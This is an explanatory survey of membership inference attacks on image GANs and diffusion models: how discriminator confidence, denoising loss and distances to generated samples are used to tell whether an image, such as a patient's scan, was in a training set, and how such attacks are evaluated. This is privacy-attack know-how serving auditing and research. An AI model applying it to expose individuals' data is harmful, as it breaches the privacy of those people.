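# Membership inference against generative models: discriminator confidence and denoising loss as attack scores

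## The membership question and how attacks are measured

A membership inference attack is an attempt to determine whether a machine-learning model was trained on a particular record, such as a photograph, a sound recording or a patient's scan. The first attacks targeted classifiers, which assign labels to inputs. Since 2017 researchers have also attacked generative models, which produce new records that resemble their training data. For images, the main targets have been generative adversarial networks (GANs) and, more recently, diffusion models. Most attacks on both compute a single score for the record and compare it with a threshold.

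For *LOGAN*, the first study of membership inference against generative models, Hayes, Melis and colleagues (2017) trained a GAN only on retina photographs with grades 2 to 4 for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. A hospital might release a generator like this so that others can make synthetic retina images without access to real patients' files. If someone who has a person's retina photograph can show that it was a training image, they have shown that the person has the disease. This example is slightly artificial, since an eye doctor could diagnose the disease from the photograph anyway. The harm is greater when the record itself does not show the trait. *A Multifaceted benchmarking of synthetic electronic health record generation models* gives the example of a dataset of HIV-positive patients, where membership alone discloses the infection. Membership discloses only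 what all the members have in common, so membership in an ordinary cross-section of patients discloses next to nothing.

Hospitals and researchers often use synthetic data because they expect it to be private. *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* (2026) points out that the data is not private if the generator reproduces its training images.

Other people want to run the same test for nearly opposite reasons. An artist may want to know whether a company trained an image generator on her drawings. Somebody who has asked a company to delete their data may want to check that the current model no longer reflects it. Hayes and colleagues also had regulators in mind, and cited DeepMind's use of British patients' medical records for purposes beyond their direct care. So the "attacker" in this literature may well be an auditor or a plaintiff. Membership inference is also older than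 its use on neural networks. Do and Alabi (2026), in *DIME*, trace it to work in genomics by Homer and colleagues, who detected one person's presence in a pooled DNA mixture by comparing that person's genotype with the mixture's gene frequencies.

### The membership game

Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, turned the question into an experiment with a coin. A slightly different version, from Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, goes like this:

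1. A challenger draws a training set from some distribution of records and trains the target model on it.
2. The challenger flips a coin. On heads, the challenger picks a record from the training set, a member. On tails, the challenger draws a fresh record from the same distribution, a non-member.
3. The attacker receives the record, some access to the model, and the ability to draw further records from the distribution. The attacker then guesses heads or tails.

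Do and Alabi keep these rules for diffusion models and also limit how many times the attacker may query the model. An attacker who guesses blindly is right half the time, so any success above that rate has to come from the model.

That last claim depends on members and non-members coming from the same distribution, which is not always the case in real tests. In *Frequency-Calibrated Membership Inference Attacks on Medical Image Diffusion Models*, Zhao, Tokuoka and colleagues (2025) tested attacks on brain scans, with members from 16 institutions and non-members all from one other. A score that only recognised images from one hospital's scanner would do well on that test without revealing anything about training. Their chest X-ray test does not have this problem, because they split the images at random.

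### What the two kinds of model compute

A GAN consists of two neural networks. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an image G(z). The discriminator D takes an image x and outputs a number D(x) between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that x came from the training data and not from the generator. Training adjusts both networks on a single objective:

min_G max_D E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

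The first average runs over training images and the second over random inputs z. Discriminator updates increase the whole expression by raising D(x) on training images and lowering it on generated ones. Generator updates decrease it by making the generator produce images on which the discriminator's output is high. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police. They proved that if the generated images followed exactly the same distribution as the real ones, the best possible discriminator would output 1/2 everywhere. The important point for membership inference is that training directly raised D(x) on the training images and on no other real images.

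A diffusion model has no discriminator. In the formulation of Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, training starts from a clean image x_0 and mixes in random Gaussian noise ε:

x_t = √ᾱ_t·x_0 + √(1−ᾱ_t)·ε

As the timestep t goes from 1 to T, the fixed constant ᾱ_t shrinks from nearly 1 to nearly 0. Ho and colleagues used T = 1000 and a schedule that gives the image a weight of about 0.95 and the noise about 0.32 at t = 100. By t = 500 the weights are about 0.28 and 0.96, and at t = 1000 almost nothing of the image is left.

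The network, written ε_θ, takes the noisy image and the timestep and outputs an estimate of the noise. Each training step picks a training image, a timestep and a fresh draw of noise at random, and adjusts the network's weights to reduce

‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

This squared error is the denoising loss. To make a new image, one starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing a little of the predicted noise each time. The loss is useful to an attacker because it can be computed for any candidate image as it was in training, by adding known noise, running the network and measuring the error.

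Whether an attacker can do any of this depends on their access to the model, which the literature divides into three levels. White-box access means access to the weights and gradients. Truong, Dang and Le (2024), in *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*, note that developers publish many pretrained diffusion models on open platforms such as Hugging Face, and anyone who downloads one has white-box access to it. But a GAN needs only its generator to make images, so a developer can publish a working GAN without the discriminator.

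Grey-box access applies mainly to diffusion models. The attacker can choose a noisy input and a timestep and read the predicted noise, but has no access to the weights. This is enough to compute the denoising loss. Do and Alabi count each such input as one query, so averaging the loss over ten draws of noise takes ten queries.

With black-box access, an attacker sees only finished samples, like a user of a text-to-image service, and cannot directly obtain D(x) or the denoising loss. *GenAI Confessions* (2025) presents a method for this setting that works on a single image or a collection. Terms vary somewhat, and *Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data* (2026) calls the middle level of access "partial black-box".

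### Scores, thresholds and error rates

The attacker computes a single number for each record, called the attack score, and compares it with a threshold, usually written τ, to decide whether the record is a member. With the denoising loss, the attacker answers "member" when the loss is at or below τ. The comparison is reversed for the discriminator's confidence D(x), where high values suggest membership.

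To test an attack, researchers train a model on part of a collection and hold the rest back, so they know which records are members. They then report the true-positive rate (TPR), which is the share of members that the attacker flags as members, and the false-positive rate (FPR), which is the share of non-members that the attacker wrongly flags. Loosening the threshold for flagging a record never lowers either rate. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR across all thresholds.

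Ten records are enough to show how to calculate the usual summary figures. The table below lists invented denoising losses for five members and five non-members, from lowest to highest. Each row gives the result of setting the threshold at that record's loss.

| Loss | Record | TPR | FPR | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | non-member | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.03 | member | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
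| 0.04 | member | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.05 | member | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 0.06 | member | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.07 | non-member | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 0.08 | non-member | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.10 | member | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 0.11 | non-member | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.12 | non-member | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the TPR and the share of non-members correctly left unflagged, ½(TPR + 1 − FPR). Do and Alabi define the attack success rate (ASR) as the best balanced accuracy over all thresholds, which here is 0.80 at τ = 0.06. The ASR is optimistic because the researcher picks the threshold knowing which samples are members. It also cannot fall below 0.5, since flagging every sample gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

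The AUC, or area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a random member looks more member-like than a random non-member, so we can compute it by counting pairs. Five members and five non-members make 25 pairs, and we count those in which the member has the lower loss. The four members with losses from 0.03 to 0.06 each have a lower loss than four of the non-members, which makes 16 pairs, and the member at 0.10 adds two more. The AUC is 18/25 = 0.72, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

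So far the attack looks respectable. But the lowest loss of all belongs to a non-member. Perhaps it is a nearly empty scan, on which any decent model predicts the noise well. An attacker who wants to be sure, and tightens the threshold until no non-member gets through, ends up flagging nobody. The figure that records this is the TPR at 1% FPR, the share of members caught when the threshold wrongly flags at most 1% of non-members. With five non-members a single mistake is already 20%, so the limit allows no mistakes, and the TPR is zero. (Five non-members are of course far too few to measure a 1% rate properly.)

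A second invented attack ranks the same ten records, from most to least member-like, as member, member, non-member, non-member, member, non-member, member, non-member, member, non-member. The pair count is 5 + 5 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 16, for an AUC of 0.64. The best threshold comes right after the first two records and gives an ASR of 0.70. This attack is worse than the first on both averages, but it identifies two of the five members with no false positives.

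The second attack is a greater concern than the first, especially as members get rarer. Suppose an insurer runs the first attack over 10,000 scans, of which 100 are members, and the rates from the table hold. At the best threshold, the insurer flags 80 members and 1,980 nonmembers, so about one flag in 26 is correct. An attack that caught 30% of members at 1% FPR would flag 30 members and 99 nonmembers, so nearly one flag in four would be correct. An artist with a claim against a company needs a higher share of correct flags than either attack gives.

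Carlini and colleagues made this argument by comparing two hypothetical attacks. One identifies the membership of 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time on any given user. Their balanced accuracy is identical, but the second attack is useless, while the first reveals whether particular people were in the training data.

They also showed the problem in a simple attack on a real image classifier, trained on 25,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs. Thresholding the classifier's loss gave a balanced accuracy of 60%. Among the 1% of pictures with the lowest losses, where predictions of membership should have been most reliable, the attack was right 48% of the time. Among the 1% with the highest losses, it was right every time. The attack was good at recognising non-members, but its TPR was no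 better than chance at any FPR below 20%. They developed their likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) to address this failure. LiRA compares a record's score with its scores under other models trained with and without that record.

The same thing happens with diffusion models. In tests by Zhao and colleagues on chest X-rays, the PIA attack, which computes its score from the noise predictor's outputs, reached an AUC of 0.601 but a TPR at 1% FPR of 0.000. On CIFAR-10, PIA had a higher AUC than its variant PIAN, 0.878 against 0.849, but PIAN identified nearly twice as many members at 1% FPR, 29.1% against 15.6%. In the same chest X-ray tests, an attack that thresholds the plain loss had an ASR of 0.521 even though its AUC was 0.390, which means that non-members tended to look more like members than the members did.

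Carlini and colleagues recommended evaluating attacks at false-positive rates (FPRs) as low as 0.1% or 0.001%. Work on diffusion models has mostly settled on 1%, and papers usually report the true-positive rate (TPR) at that FPR alongside ASR and AUC. Sample size may be part of the reason for choosing 1%. Of the 3,600 non-member X-rays that Zhao and colleagues used, 1% is 36 images and 0.1% is three or four. *LeakBoost* (2026) uses TPR at low FPR and the area under only the low-FPR part of the curve as primary measures, and keeps the full AUC mainly for comparison with older work.

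### Why a training record should score differently

These measures rise above chance only if members and non-members score differently. The standard reason to expect a difference is overfitting. Training reduces a model's error on the training records, and some of that improvement does not carry over to other records from the same source.

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, measured the connection on classifiers trained through Google's prediction service. They grouped shoppers' purchase records into between 2 and 100 classes. With two classes, the classifier was 99.9% accurate on its training records and 98.4% accurate on other records. The attack's precision (the share of "member" answers that were right) was 0.505, where guessing gives 0.5. With 100 classes, the accuracies were 99.9% and 65.9%, and the precision rose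 to 0.935.

Yeom and colleagues gave the connection a short proof. Their measure is the attacker's advantage, TPR minus FPR, which is zero for guessing. Suppose the model's loss on a record can never exceed some bound B. The attacker computes the loss ℓ and answers "non-member" with probability ℓ/B. On fresh records this answer comes up with an average probability of (mean loss on fresh records)/B, and on members with (mean loss on members)/B. Subtract the second from the first and the result is the advantage:

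advantage = (mean loss on fresh records − mean loss on members) / B

The quantity in the brackets is the generalisation error, the usual definition of overfitting. For a classifier whose loss is 1 when the label is wrong and 0 when it is right, B is 1, and the advantage is the gap between training and test accuracy. The CIFAR-10 classifier of Carlini and colleagues had a gap of 8 percentage points, so this crude attacker would be right 54% of the time. The theorem guarantees some advantage averaged over many records, but it does not establish whether any single member can be identified with confidence.

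Overfitting alone does not determine how well an attack works. In the experiments of Shokri and colleagues, a classifier of people's locations and the 50-class purchase classifier had similar accuracy gaps, about 33 and 31 points, but the attack's precision was 0.678 on the first and 0.860 on the second. They concluded that the structure and type of the model also matter. Yeom and colleagues proved that a model can reveal its members almost perfectly while hardly overfitting. Their construction needs a dishonest training algorithm that plants answers to secret queries known only to an accomplice. The proof shows that overfitting is not necessary for membership inference, but it is of little use for judging models that people train honestly.

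Hayes and colleagues expected generative models to be harder to attack than classifiers, because a generator doesn't label records and so gives an attacker no confidence in the correct label. The nearest substitutes are the discriminator's confidence, D(x), and the denoising loss. Training raises D(x) and lowers the denoising loss on members, but how much smaller these effects are on other images is an open question.

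An early result suggested that the gap between training and test losses could be small for diffusion models. Ho and colleagues reported an upper bound on the number of bits their CIFAR-10 model would need to encode an image, which is essentially a weighted sum of denoising losses over all timesteps. The bound was 3.75 bits per colour value on test images and 3.72 on training images. Over the 3,072 colour values in an image, the difference is about 90 bits in 11,500, or less than 1%. Some images are also harder to denoise than others, whether or not the model trained on them, so an attacker looking at a single loss cannot tell whether it reflects membership or the difficulty of the image.

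## The discriminator's confidence as an attack score (2017)

A generator outputs only an image, without the label confidences that an attacker can compare when targeting a classifier. Hayes and colleagues pointed out that this also makes overfitting hard to detect, even for the people who train the model.

Hayes and colleagues first tried an attack based on distance, which did no better than guessing on photographs of faces and on CIFAR-10. If a generator has memorised its training images, its samples should resemble them, so members should lie closer to the samples than non-members do. They drew samples from a GAN, measured the Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squared pixel differences) from each sample to each candidate image, and picked the candidates with the smallest average distance.

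The averaging probably explains much of the failure. Write g for a generated image and μ for the average of all generated images. For squared distances,

E‖x − g‖² = ‖x − μ‖² + E‖g − μ‖²

The last term is the same for every candidate x, so sorting by average squared distance amounts to sorting by distance from μ, which is a blur. If the generator reproduces a candidate exactly in one sample out of a thousand, the candidate's average hardly changes. (The identity is not exact for the plain distances in the experiment, but the problem is much the same.)

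A GAN does have one part that outputs a confidence, the discriminator, and the main attack uses it directly.

### Ranking candidates with the target's discriminator

The white-box attack of Hayes and colleagues has four steps:

1. The attacker assembles n + m candidate images, of which n are members and m are not. The attacker knows n, the size of the training set, but not which images belong to it.
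2. The attacker copies the target model's discriminator D.
3. The attacker feeds every candidate x to the copy and records D(x).
4. The attacker sorts the candidates from highest to lowest D(x) and calls the top n members.

The attacker trains nothing and runs the discriminator once per candidate. The attack works only if the discriminator has overfitted, so that it assigns higher confidence to its training images than to other real images.

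Few attackers would know n exactly. Hayes and colleagues suggest setting a minimum confidence instead, because members tend to rank near the top. They found that members made up a larger share of the highest-ranked fifth of an attack's picks than of all its picks.

Accuracy here means the share of the top n candidates that are members, which differs from the usual meaning. With n members and m non-members, the baseline is n/(n + m) rather than 50%, because an attacker who picks n candidates at random gets that share right on average. In the main tests, members made up 10% of the candidates, so guessing scores 10% and an accuracy of 50% would be five times the chance level.

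We can convert this accuracy, a, into the error rates of the membership game. The attacker flags n records, which is also the number of members, so the TPR equals a. The other (1 − a)n flags fall on the m non-members, so the FPR is (1 − a)n/m. If 10% of the records are members, m is 9n and the FPR is (1 − a)/9. At 40% accuracy, the attack catches 40% of members and flags 6.7% of non-members. An FPR of 1% requires 91% accuracy.

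This attack's success rates are easy to misread unless they are compared with guessing. In *Assessing the Effectiveness of Membership Inference on Generative Music*, Chow, Samiullah and colleagues (2025) ran the same attack on MuseGAN, a GAN that composes short pieces for five instruments. They trained one model on about half of their 26,154 samples and another on about a tenth, for ten times as many rounds, expecting the long-trained model to be easier to attack. The attack's average success rate was 50.4% on the half-data model and 11% on the long-trained one, which they describe as an even worse performance. But guessing gives 49.7% and 10.1% respectively, so the attack was close to chance on both models and, if anything, slightly further above it on the long-trained one.

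Chow and colleagues also report an overall accuracy of 82% on that model, counting correct "non-member" answers, and suggest that the discriminator may be too cautious about calling a sample a training sample. Random guessing under the top-n rule would give the same accuracy, because the rule flags 10.1% of the candidates whatever the discriminator outputs, and flagging 10.1% at random is right 0.101² + 0.899² ≈ 82% of the time. They suggest that the result may be weak because their limited computing budget produced little overfitting, or because the repetitiveness of music makes members and non-members hard to tell apart.

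### Probability or logit

Most discriminators compute an unbounded number u and then squash it into a probability with the sigmoid function, D = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). Since 1 − D = e^(−u)/(1 + e^(−u)), dividing one by the other gives

D/(1 − D) = e^u, so log(D/(1 − D)) = u

This u is the discriminator logit. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 correspond to logits of 0, 2.20 and 4.60. The logit increases with the probability, so both rank the candidates in the same order and give the same top n images, ROC curve, AUC and TPR at any FPR.

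Accounts of the attack differ on whether it sorts by probabilities or logits, but both give the same ranking. Hayes and colleagues sorted probabilities, while *Are Diffusion Models Vulnerable to Membership Inference Attacks?* (2023) describes their attack as using logits. *On the MIA Vulnerability Gap Between Private GANs and Diffusion Models* (Sebag, Franceschi and colleagues, 2025) uses the raw logit as the score and applies the sigmoid only inside the training loss. Some discriminators have no sigmoid. MuseGAN's discriminator, for example, returns an unbounded score that is higher for music it treats as real, and an attacker can sort by that score too.

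Rounding is still one good reason to prefer the logit. In single-precision arithmetic, the usual format for neural networks, the sigmoid of anything above about 17 rounds to exactly 1, so candidates with logits of 18 and 25 get the same probability. These ties occur at the top of the ranking, where an attacker who wants few false positives has to set the threshold. Carlini and colleagues had a related problem with classifiers and found that how the logit is computed matters when the confidence is close to 1. With a discriminator, the attacker can avoid the problem by reading u before the sigmoid is applied.

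The probability and the logit are also no longer equivalent once an attacker averages or subtracts scores. Suppose an attacker has two photographs of each of two people, and the discriminator outputs 0.5 and 0.99 for the first person's photographs and 0.8 for both of the second person's. The second person has the higher average probability (0.80 against 0.745), but the first has the higher average logit (2.30 against 1.39). When Carlini and colleagues added logit scaling to an older attack, which compares a record's loss with its average loss under models trained without that record, the TPR at 0.1% FPR nearly quadrupled.

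Some attacks, such as LiRA, fit a bell curve to a record's scores under many models. Probabilities from a confident model cluster near 1 and fit a bell curve badly, whereas logits fit it fairly well. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) still gives this reason for using logits. The evidence comes from classifiers, but the function that squashes logits into probabilities has the same effect on a discriminator's output.

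### Results on three kinds of GAN

Hayes and colleagues attacked three kinds of model. DCGAN is a GAN built from convolutional networks, the standard design for images at the time. DCGAN+VAE combines DCGAN with a variational autoencoder, a model that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs it from that code. One network serves as both the GAN's generator and the autoencoder's decoder. In BEGAN, the discriminator is itself an autoencoder, and its training loss depends on how well it reconstructs real and generated images.

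They used three collections: 13,233 photographs of faces from the web (Labeled Faces in the Wild), the 60,000 small pictures of CIFAR-10, and 88,702 retina photographs. For the faces and CIFAR-10, they trained on a random 10% and used the rest as non-members. They trained the retina model on the photographs with grades 2 to 4, which made up 19.7% of that collection. The table gives the accuracy of their best attacks, including two that don't use the target's discriminator.

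| Attack | Faces | CIFAR-10 | Retinas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target's own discriminator | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Attacker's discriminator, no knowledge of members | 40% | 37% | 22% |
| Attacker's discriminator, partial knowledge | 60% | 58% | 81% |
| Guessing | 10% | 10% | 20% |

An accuracy of 100% means that all 1,323 member faces had a higher D(x) than any of the 11,910 non-member faces.

The attack became this accurate only after the models had trained for many epochs (passes through the training set). On the random 10% of faces, it reached 100% accuracy against both DCGAN and DCGAN+VAE after 250 epochs. On CIFAR-10, it took 400 epochs to reach 100% against DCGAN. Against DCGAN+VAE, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed between 10% and 20% until about epoch 250 and then climbed to 80% by epoch 400, so an audit at epoch 200 would have found almost no leakage.

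These training runs are not unreasonably long. Hayes and colleagues note that the original DCGAN and BEGAN papers report 2 and 1.5 times as many updates, respectively, after adjusting for the size of the training set. They also found that the attack became more accurate as the visual quality of the generated faces improved, so a developer who stops training early to protect the members may have to accept worse images.

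BEGAN was the exception, as the attack reached only 19% on CIFAR-10 after 400 epochs, 9 percentage points above guessing, although the generated images were good. This corresponds to a TPR of 19% at an FPR of 9%. Hayes and colleagues take this as evidence that a model which generalises well also protects its members. But the attack reached 62% against the same architecture trained on the random 10% of faces, so choosing BEGAN does not guarantee protection. The face model had 1,323 training images and the CIFAR-10 model had 6,000, which may explain some of the difference.

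The 95% on retinas is weaker evidence than the other two figures. Guessing gives 20% there, which is consistent with testing on the whole collection, with the photographs graded 0 and 1 as non-members. If so, every member came from an eye with moderate or severe disease and every non-member from an eye with little or none. A discriminator trained without healthy retinas might give them lower scores simply because they differ from its training images. The random splits of faces and CIFAR-10 rule out this explanation, and they gave stronger results.

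Another test on faces calls for similar caution. The training set consisted of photographs of the ten people who appear most often in the collection, and the non-members were photographs of other people, so recognising a person would help the attack as much as recognising a photograph. The attack reached 80% after 100 epochs, and after 400 it reached 98% against DCGAN and 97% against DCGAN+VAE. Against BEGAN it reached 60%.

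Hayes and colleagues report almost 100% success whatever share of a collection they trained on, but none of their collections was very large. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *GAN-Leaks*, repeated the attack on other GANs and found it less successful on larger training sets. With medGAN, which generates patient records, the AUC fell from 1.00 for 64 training records to 0.73 for 8,192. With a Wasserstein GAN on the same hospital data, it was still 0.98 at 8,192. On celebrity photographs, with training sets of up to 20,000 images, the AUC ranged from 0.61 to 0.91 depending on the GAN. These attacks are strong, but some fall well short of a perfect ranking. Chen and colleagues also complain that the generated faces in the 2017 study were not visually pleasing. This matters because developers are more likely to release a good generator than a poor one.

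### Attacks without the target's discriminator

The larger practical objection is that an attacker will rarely have the discriminator. Hayes and colleagues imagined that it might leak in a data breach, or that a company might ship the whole GAN to mobile phones. Chen and colleagues point out that developers normally discard the discriminator after training, and that an outsider would have it only if the developers published the full model for others to train further. *Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data* leaves the white-box attack out of its privacy tests for this reason. Developers can still run the attack on their own models before releasing the generator.

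For attackers without access to the target's discriminator, Hayes and colleagues devised a black-box attack that uses a surrogate. The attacker draws samples from the target model and trains a new GAN on them as its real images. The new GAN's discriminator learns to tell the target's samples from those of the new generator. The attacker then uses it to score the candidates and, as before, labels the n highest-scoring ones as members. If the target's samples resemble its members more than they resemble other images, the surrogate should score the members higher. The attacker needs only samples from the target, so the target does not have to be a GAN.

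The signal is much weaker because the surrogate learns about the members only through the images that the target generates. Against DCGAN, the attack's accuracy was 40% on faces and 37% on CIFAR-10. This is about four times the guessing rate, but most of the images it flagged were not members. On retinas, the accuracy was 22%, barely above the 20% expected from guessing.

The attacker does not need to know the target's architecture. With a DCGAN as the surrogate, the attack's accuracy on faces was 38% against DCGAN+VAE, almost the same as against DCGAN. On CIFAR-10 it was 20% against DCGAN+VAE and 37% against DCGAN. The mismatch in architecture may not explain this gap, because the attack was also less accurate against DCGAN+VAE on CIFAR-10 when the attacker had the target's own discriminator.

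The best results took 50,000 training steps with 32 samples each, or 1.6 million samples from the target. Hayes and colleagues put this at 42 minutes on one graphics card and $2,352 at the prices Google then charged for queries to its classifiers. Limiting the number of samples per customer would make the attack slower or more expensive.

The attack's advantage over guessing also shrank as members made up a larger share of the candidates, and it was negligible at 90%. Hayes and colleagues suspect that a small number of training records are inherently hard to pick out. But part of the decline must come from the measure itself, because guessing already scores 90% when 90% of candidates are members, and even a perfect attack can add only ten points.

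### Partial knowledge of the data

An attacker may already know some of the members, for instance from pictures on social networks or from an earlier leak. Hayes and colleagues tested how much it helps to include known images in the surrogate's training. The attacker adds known members to the target's samples, which are labeled "real", and known non-members to the surrogate generator's samples, which are labeled "fake". The attacker has to wait 1,000 steps before adding the known images, because adding them sooner produced a weaker discriminator.

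When the attacker knew 20% of the members (264 faces in the face dataset), accuracy rose from 40% to nearly 60% on faces but did not rise on CIFAR-10. When the attacker knew 30% of both the members and the non-members, accuracy reached 60% on faces and 58% on CIFAR-10. The same knowledge helped less without a surrogate generator. A discriminator trained only to separate the target's samples and the known members from the known non-members reached 50% on faces and 33% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 figure is below the 37% that the surrogate GAN reached without any knowledge of the data.

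On retina images, partial knowledge raised the accuracy from 22% to 81%, by far the largest gain. Much of that gain may well have had little to do with membership.

If the non-member images all showed healthy or nearly healthy eyes, the surrogate also learned from the known images to tell diseased retinas from healthy ones. A disease detector would then do well on this test without access to the target model.

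When Hayes and colleagues gave the attacker only non-members, by training a discriminator to separate the target's samples from 20% of them, the attack did no better than guessing on faces or CIFAR-10. This result deserves more attention because later privacy tests use much the same design. *Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data* describes a test that trains a classifier to separate synthetic records from auxiliary ones, such as other patients' records from the same hospital, and uses the classifier's output as the attack score. The original version failed on the kind of GAN whose own discriminator could be used to identify every member. Low attack accuracy on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a model is private, at least for images.

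### Scores based on distance to generated samples

Other researchers went back to distance and dropped the averaging. Hilprecht, Härterich and Bernau (2019), in *Monte Carlo and Reconstruction Membership Inference Attacks against Generative Models*, count only the generated samples that land close to the candidate. With k samples g_1, …, g_k, a distance d and a radius ε, the Monte Carlo score is

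f(x) = (1/k) · (number of samples with d(g_i, x) ≤ ε)

A high score suggests membership. Chen and colleagues use the distance from the candidate to its nearest generated sample, which removes the need to choose a radius. An attacker who can choose the generator's input z can search for the z that best reproduces the candidate instead of relying on random samples, and access to the weights makes this search more accurate. They also subtract the corresponding distance for a reference GAN trained on other data, because some images are hard for any generator to reproduce.

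Chen and colleagues used celebrity photographs to compare these scores with the discriminator attacks. The table gives each attack's AUC against four GANs, with the reference GAN's distance subtracted in the three nearest-sample rows.

| Attack score | PGGAN | WGAN-GP | DCGAN | VAEGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, samples only | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Nearest sample, samples only | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
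| Surrogate discriminator, samples only | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Nearest sample, attacker chooses z | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Nearest sample, generator's weights | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Target's own discriminator | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.61 |

When the attacker has only samples from the model, no score does much better than guessing. Scoring candidates with the target's discriminator gives the best attack on every model except VAEGAN, which combines a GAN with a variational autoencoder. VAEGAN is trained partly to reconstruct its training images, which favours an attack that measures how well the generator can reproduce a candidate.

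Distance-based attacks work much better on small training sets. With up to 512 celebrity photographs, the nearest-sample score had an AUC above 0.95 against both PGGAN and WGAN-GP using only generated samples. With 20,000 photographs, the AUC fell to 0.51. The choice of distance metric also matters. Chow and colleagues tried the Monte Carlo score on MuseGAN with plain Euclidean distance and got between 48% and 51% on balanced sets of members and non-members, where guessing gives 50%. They suggest that Euclidean distance between two pieces of music, represented as grids of notes, is a poor measure of whether they sound alike.

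## Why a discriminator favours its training images

The attack of Hayes and colleagues works only if the discriminator gives members higher scores than other real images. The GAN objective trains the discriminator only to separate real images from generated ones, and a discriminator that did this perfectly would be useless to the attacker. Membership leaks because the discriminator learns what real images look like from a limited number of them.

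### The ideal discriminator

Goodfellow and colleagues worked out the best discriminator for a fixed generator. Write p_data(x) for the probability density of an image x among real images and p_g(x) for its density among generated ones. The image x contributes this much to the discriminator's objective:

p_data(x)·log D(x) + p_g(x)·log(1 − D(x))

If the discriminator can take any value at any image, we can maximise this separately for each x. Setting the derivative to zero gives p_data/D = p_g/(1 − D), and therefore

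D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

Dividing D by 1 − D cancels the denominator, so the discriminator logit is

log p_data(x) − log p_g(x)

An image three times as common among real images as among generated ones gets D = 0.75 and a logit of log 3, or about 1.10. At the theoretical equilibrium the two densities are equal, so the logit is 0 for every image and the attacker learns nothing from it.

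Before equilibrium, the ideal logit, log(p_data/p_g), varies between images, but it still doesn't favour members. Members and non-members come from the same p_data, so the two groups' logits can differ systematically only through p_g. If the generator produces near-copies of its training images, p_g is higher at those images and the logit is lower.

Lin, Sekar and Fanti (2022), in *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples*, give a more formal reason to expect this reversal. They assume that training is more likely to end in a generator that gives the training images high density. Under their assumption, an attacker who knows the generator should regard members as draws from p_g and non-members as draws from p_data. The best attack score is then log p_g − log p_data, which is exactly the negative of the ideal logit. So ranking candidates by an ideal discriminator would put the members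 last, and the 2017 attack succeeded because real discriminators are far from ideal. (The surrogate discriminator in the black-box attack does not have this problem, since the target's samples serve as its "real" images.)

### A finite training set

In practice the discriminator trains on m images, not the whole distribution, so p_data in the formula becomes a spike of weight 1/m at each training image and zero everywhere else. A generator with continuous output has zero probability of producing a training image exactly. An unrestricted discriminator can therefore output 1 on every training image and 0 on everything else, including real images it has not seen, which would make it a perfect membership test.

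Even a perfect generator would not stop the discriminator from favouring its training images. In *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) compared a high-dimensional Gaussian distribution with a finite sample drawn from it. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two, which the original GAN objective measures when the discriminator is unrestricted, took its largest possible value, log 2. Goodfellow and colleagues had already noted that fully optimising the discriminator on a finite dataset would overfit, and instead alternated single updates of the discriminator and generator.

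A real network has a limited number of weights, so it cannot take an arbitrary value at every image. Arora and colleagues proved that with enough training images, the objective computed on them is within ε of its true value for every discriminator of a given size. The number needed grows roughly as (number of weights)/ε². For a million weights and ε = 0.1, this is 100 million images, before constant and logarithmic factors. Hayes and colleagues trained their face models on 1,323 images. With so few, the theorem doesn't rule out overfitting, but it doesn't prove that the models must overfit.

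Real networks are also fairly smooth. If the logit can change by at most K per unit of distance between images, a member can outscore a non-member at distance d by at most K·d. Raising the output on one photograph also tends to raise it on similar photographs, so part of the increase carries over to non-members. A real discriminator falls between the ideal formula and the lookup table, depending on the number of training images, how similar they are, the length of training and the regularisation.

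A discriminator's high confidence in an image does not by itself show that the image was in the training set. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, trained a DCGAN for up to 25 epochs, froze the generator and trained a new discriminator from scratch. Its accuracy reached 1, sometimes in fewer than 50 updates, even though the samples after 25 epochs looked very good. They also proved that a perfect discriminator exists whenever real and generated images lie on thin surfaces in image space that do not line up. Such a discriminator outputs 1 on practically all real images, whether or not they were in the training set. An attacker who sees D(x) = 0.99 therefore also needs to know what scores the discriminator gives to real images outside the training set.

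### Measuring the drift

Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020), in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, made that comparison during training. They trained StyleGAN2, a GAN for realistic images, on subsets of a collection of 70,000 faces and recorded the discriminator's raw logits. The logits of training and generated images overlapped at first, then drifted apart, while those of held-out faces became more and more like those of generated images. Image quality began to fall around when the overlap disappeared, which happened earlier with less data. Developers therefore have a reason to prevent this drift even if they do not care about privacy.

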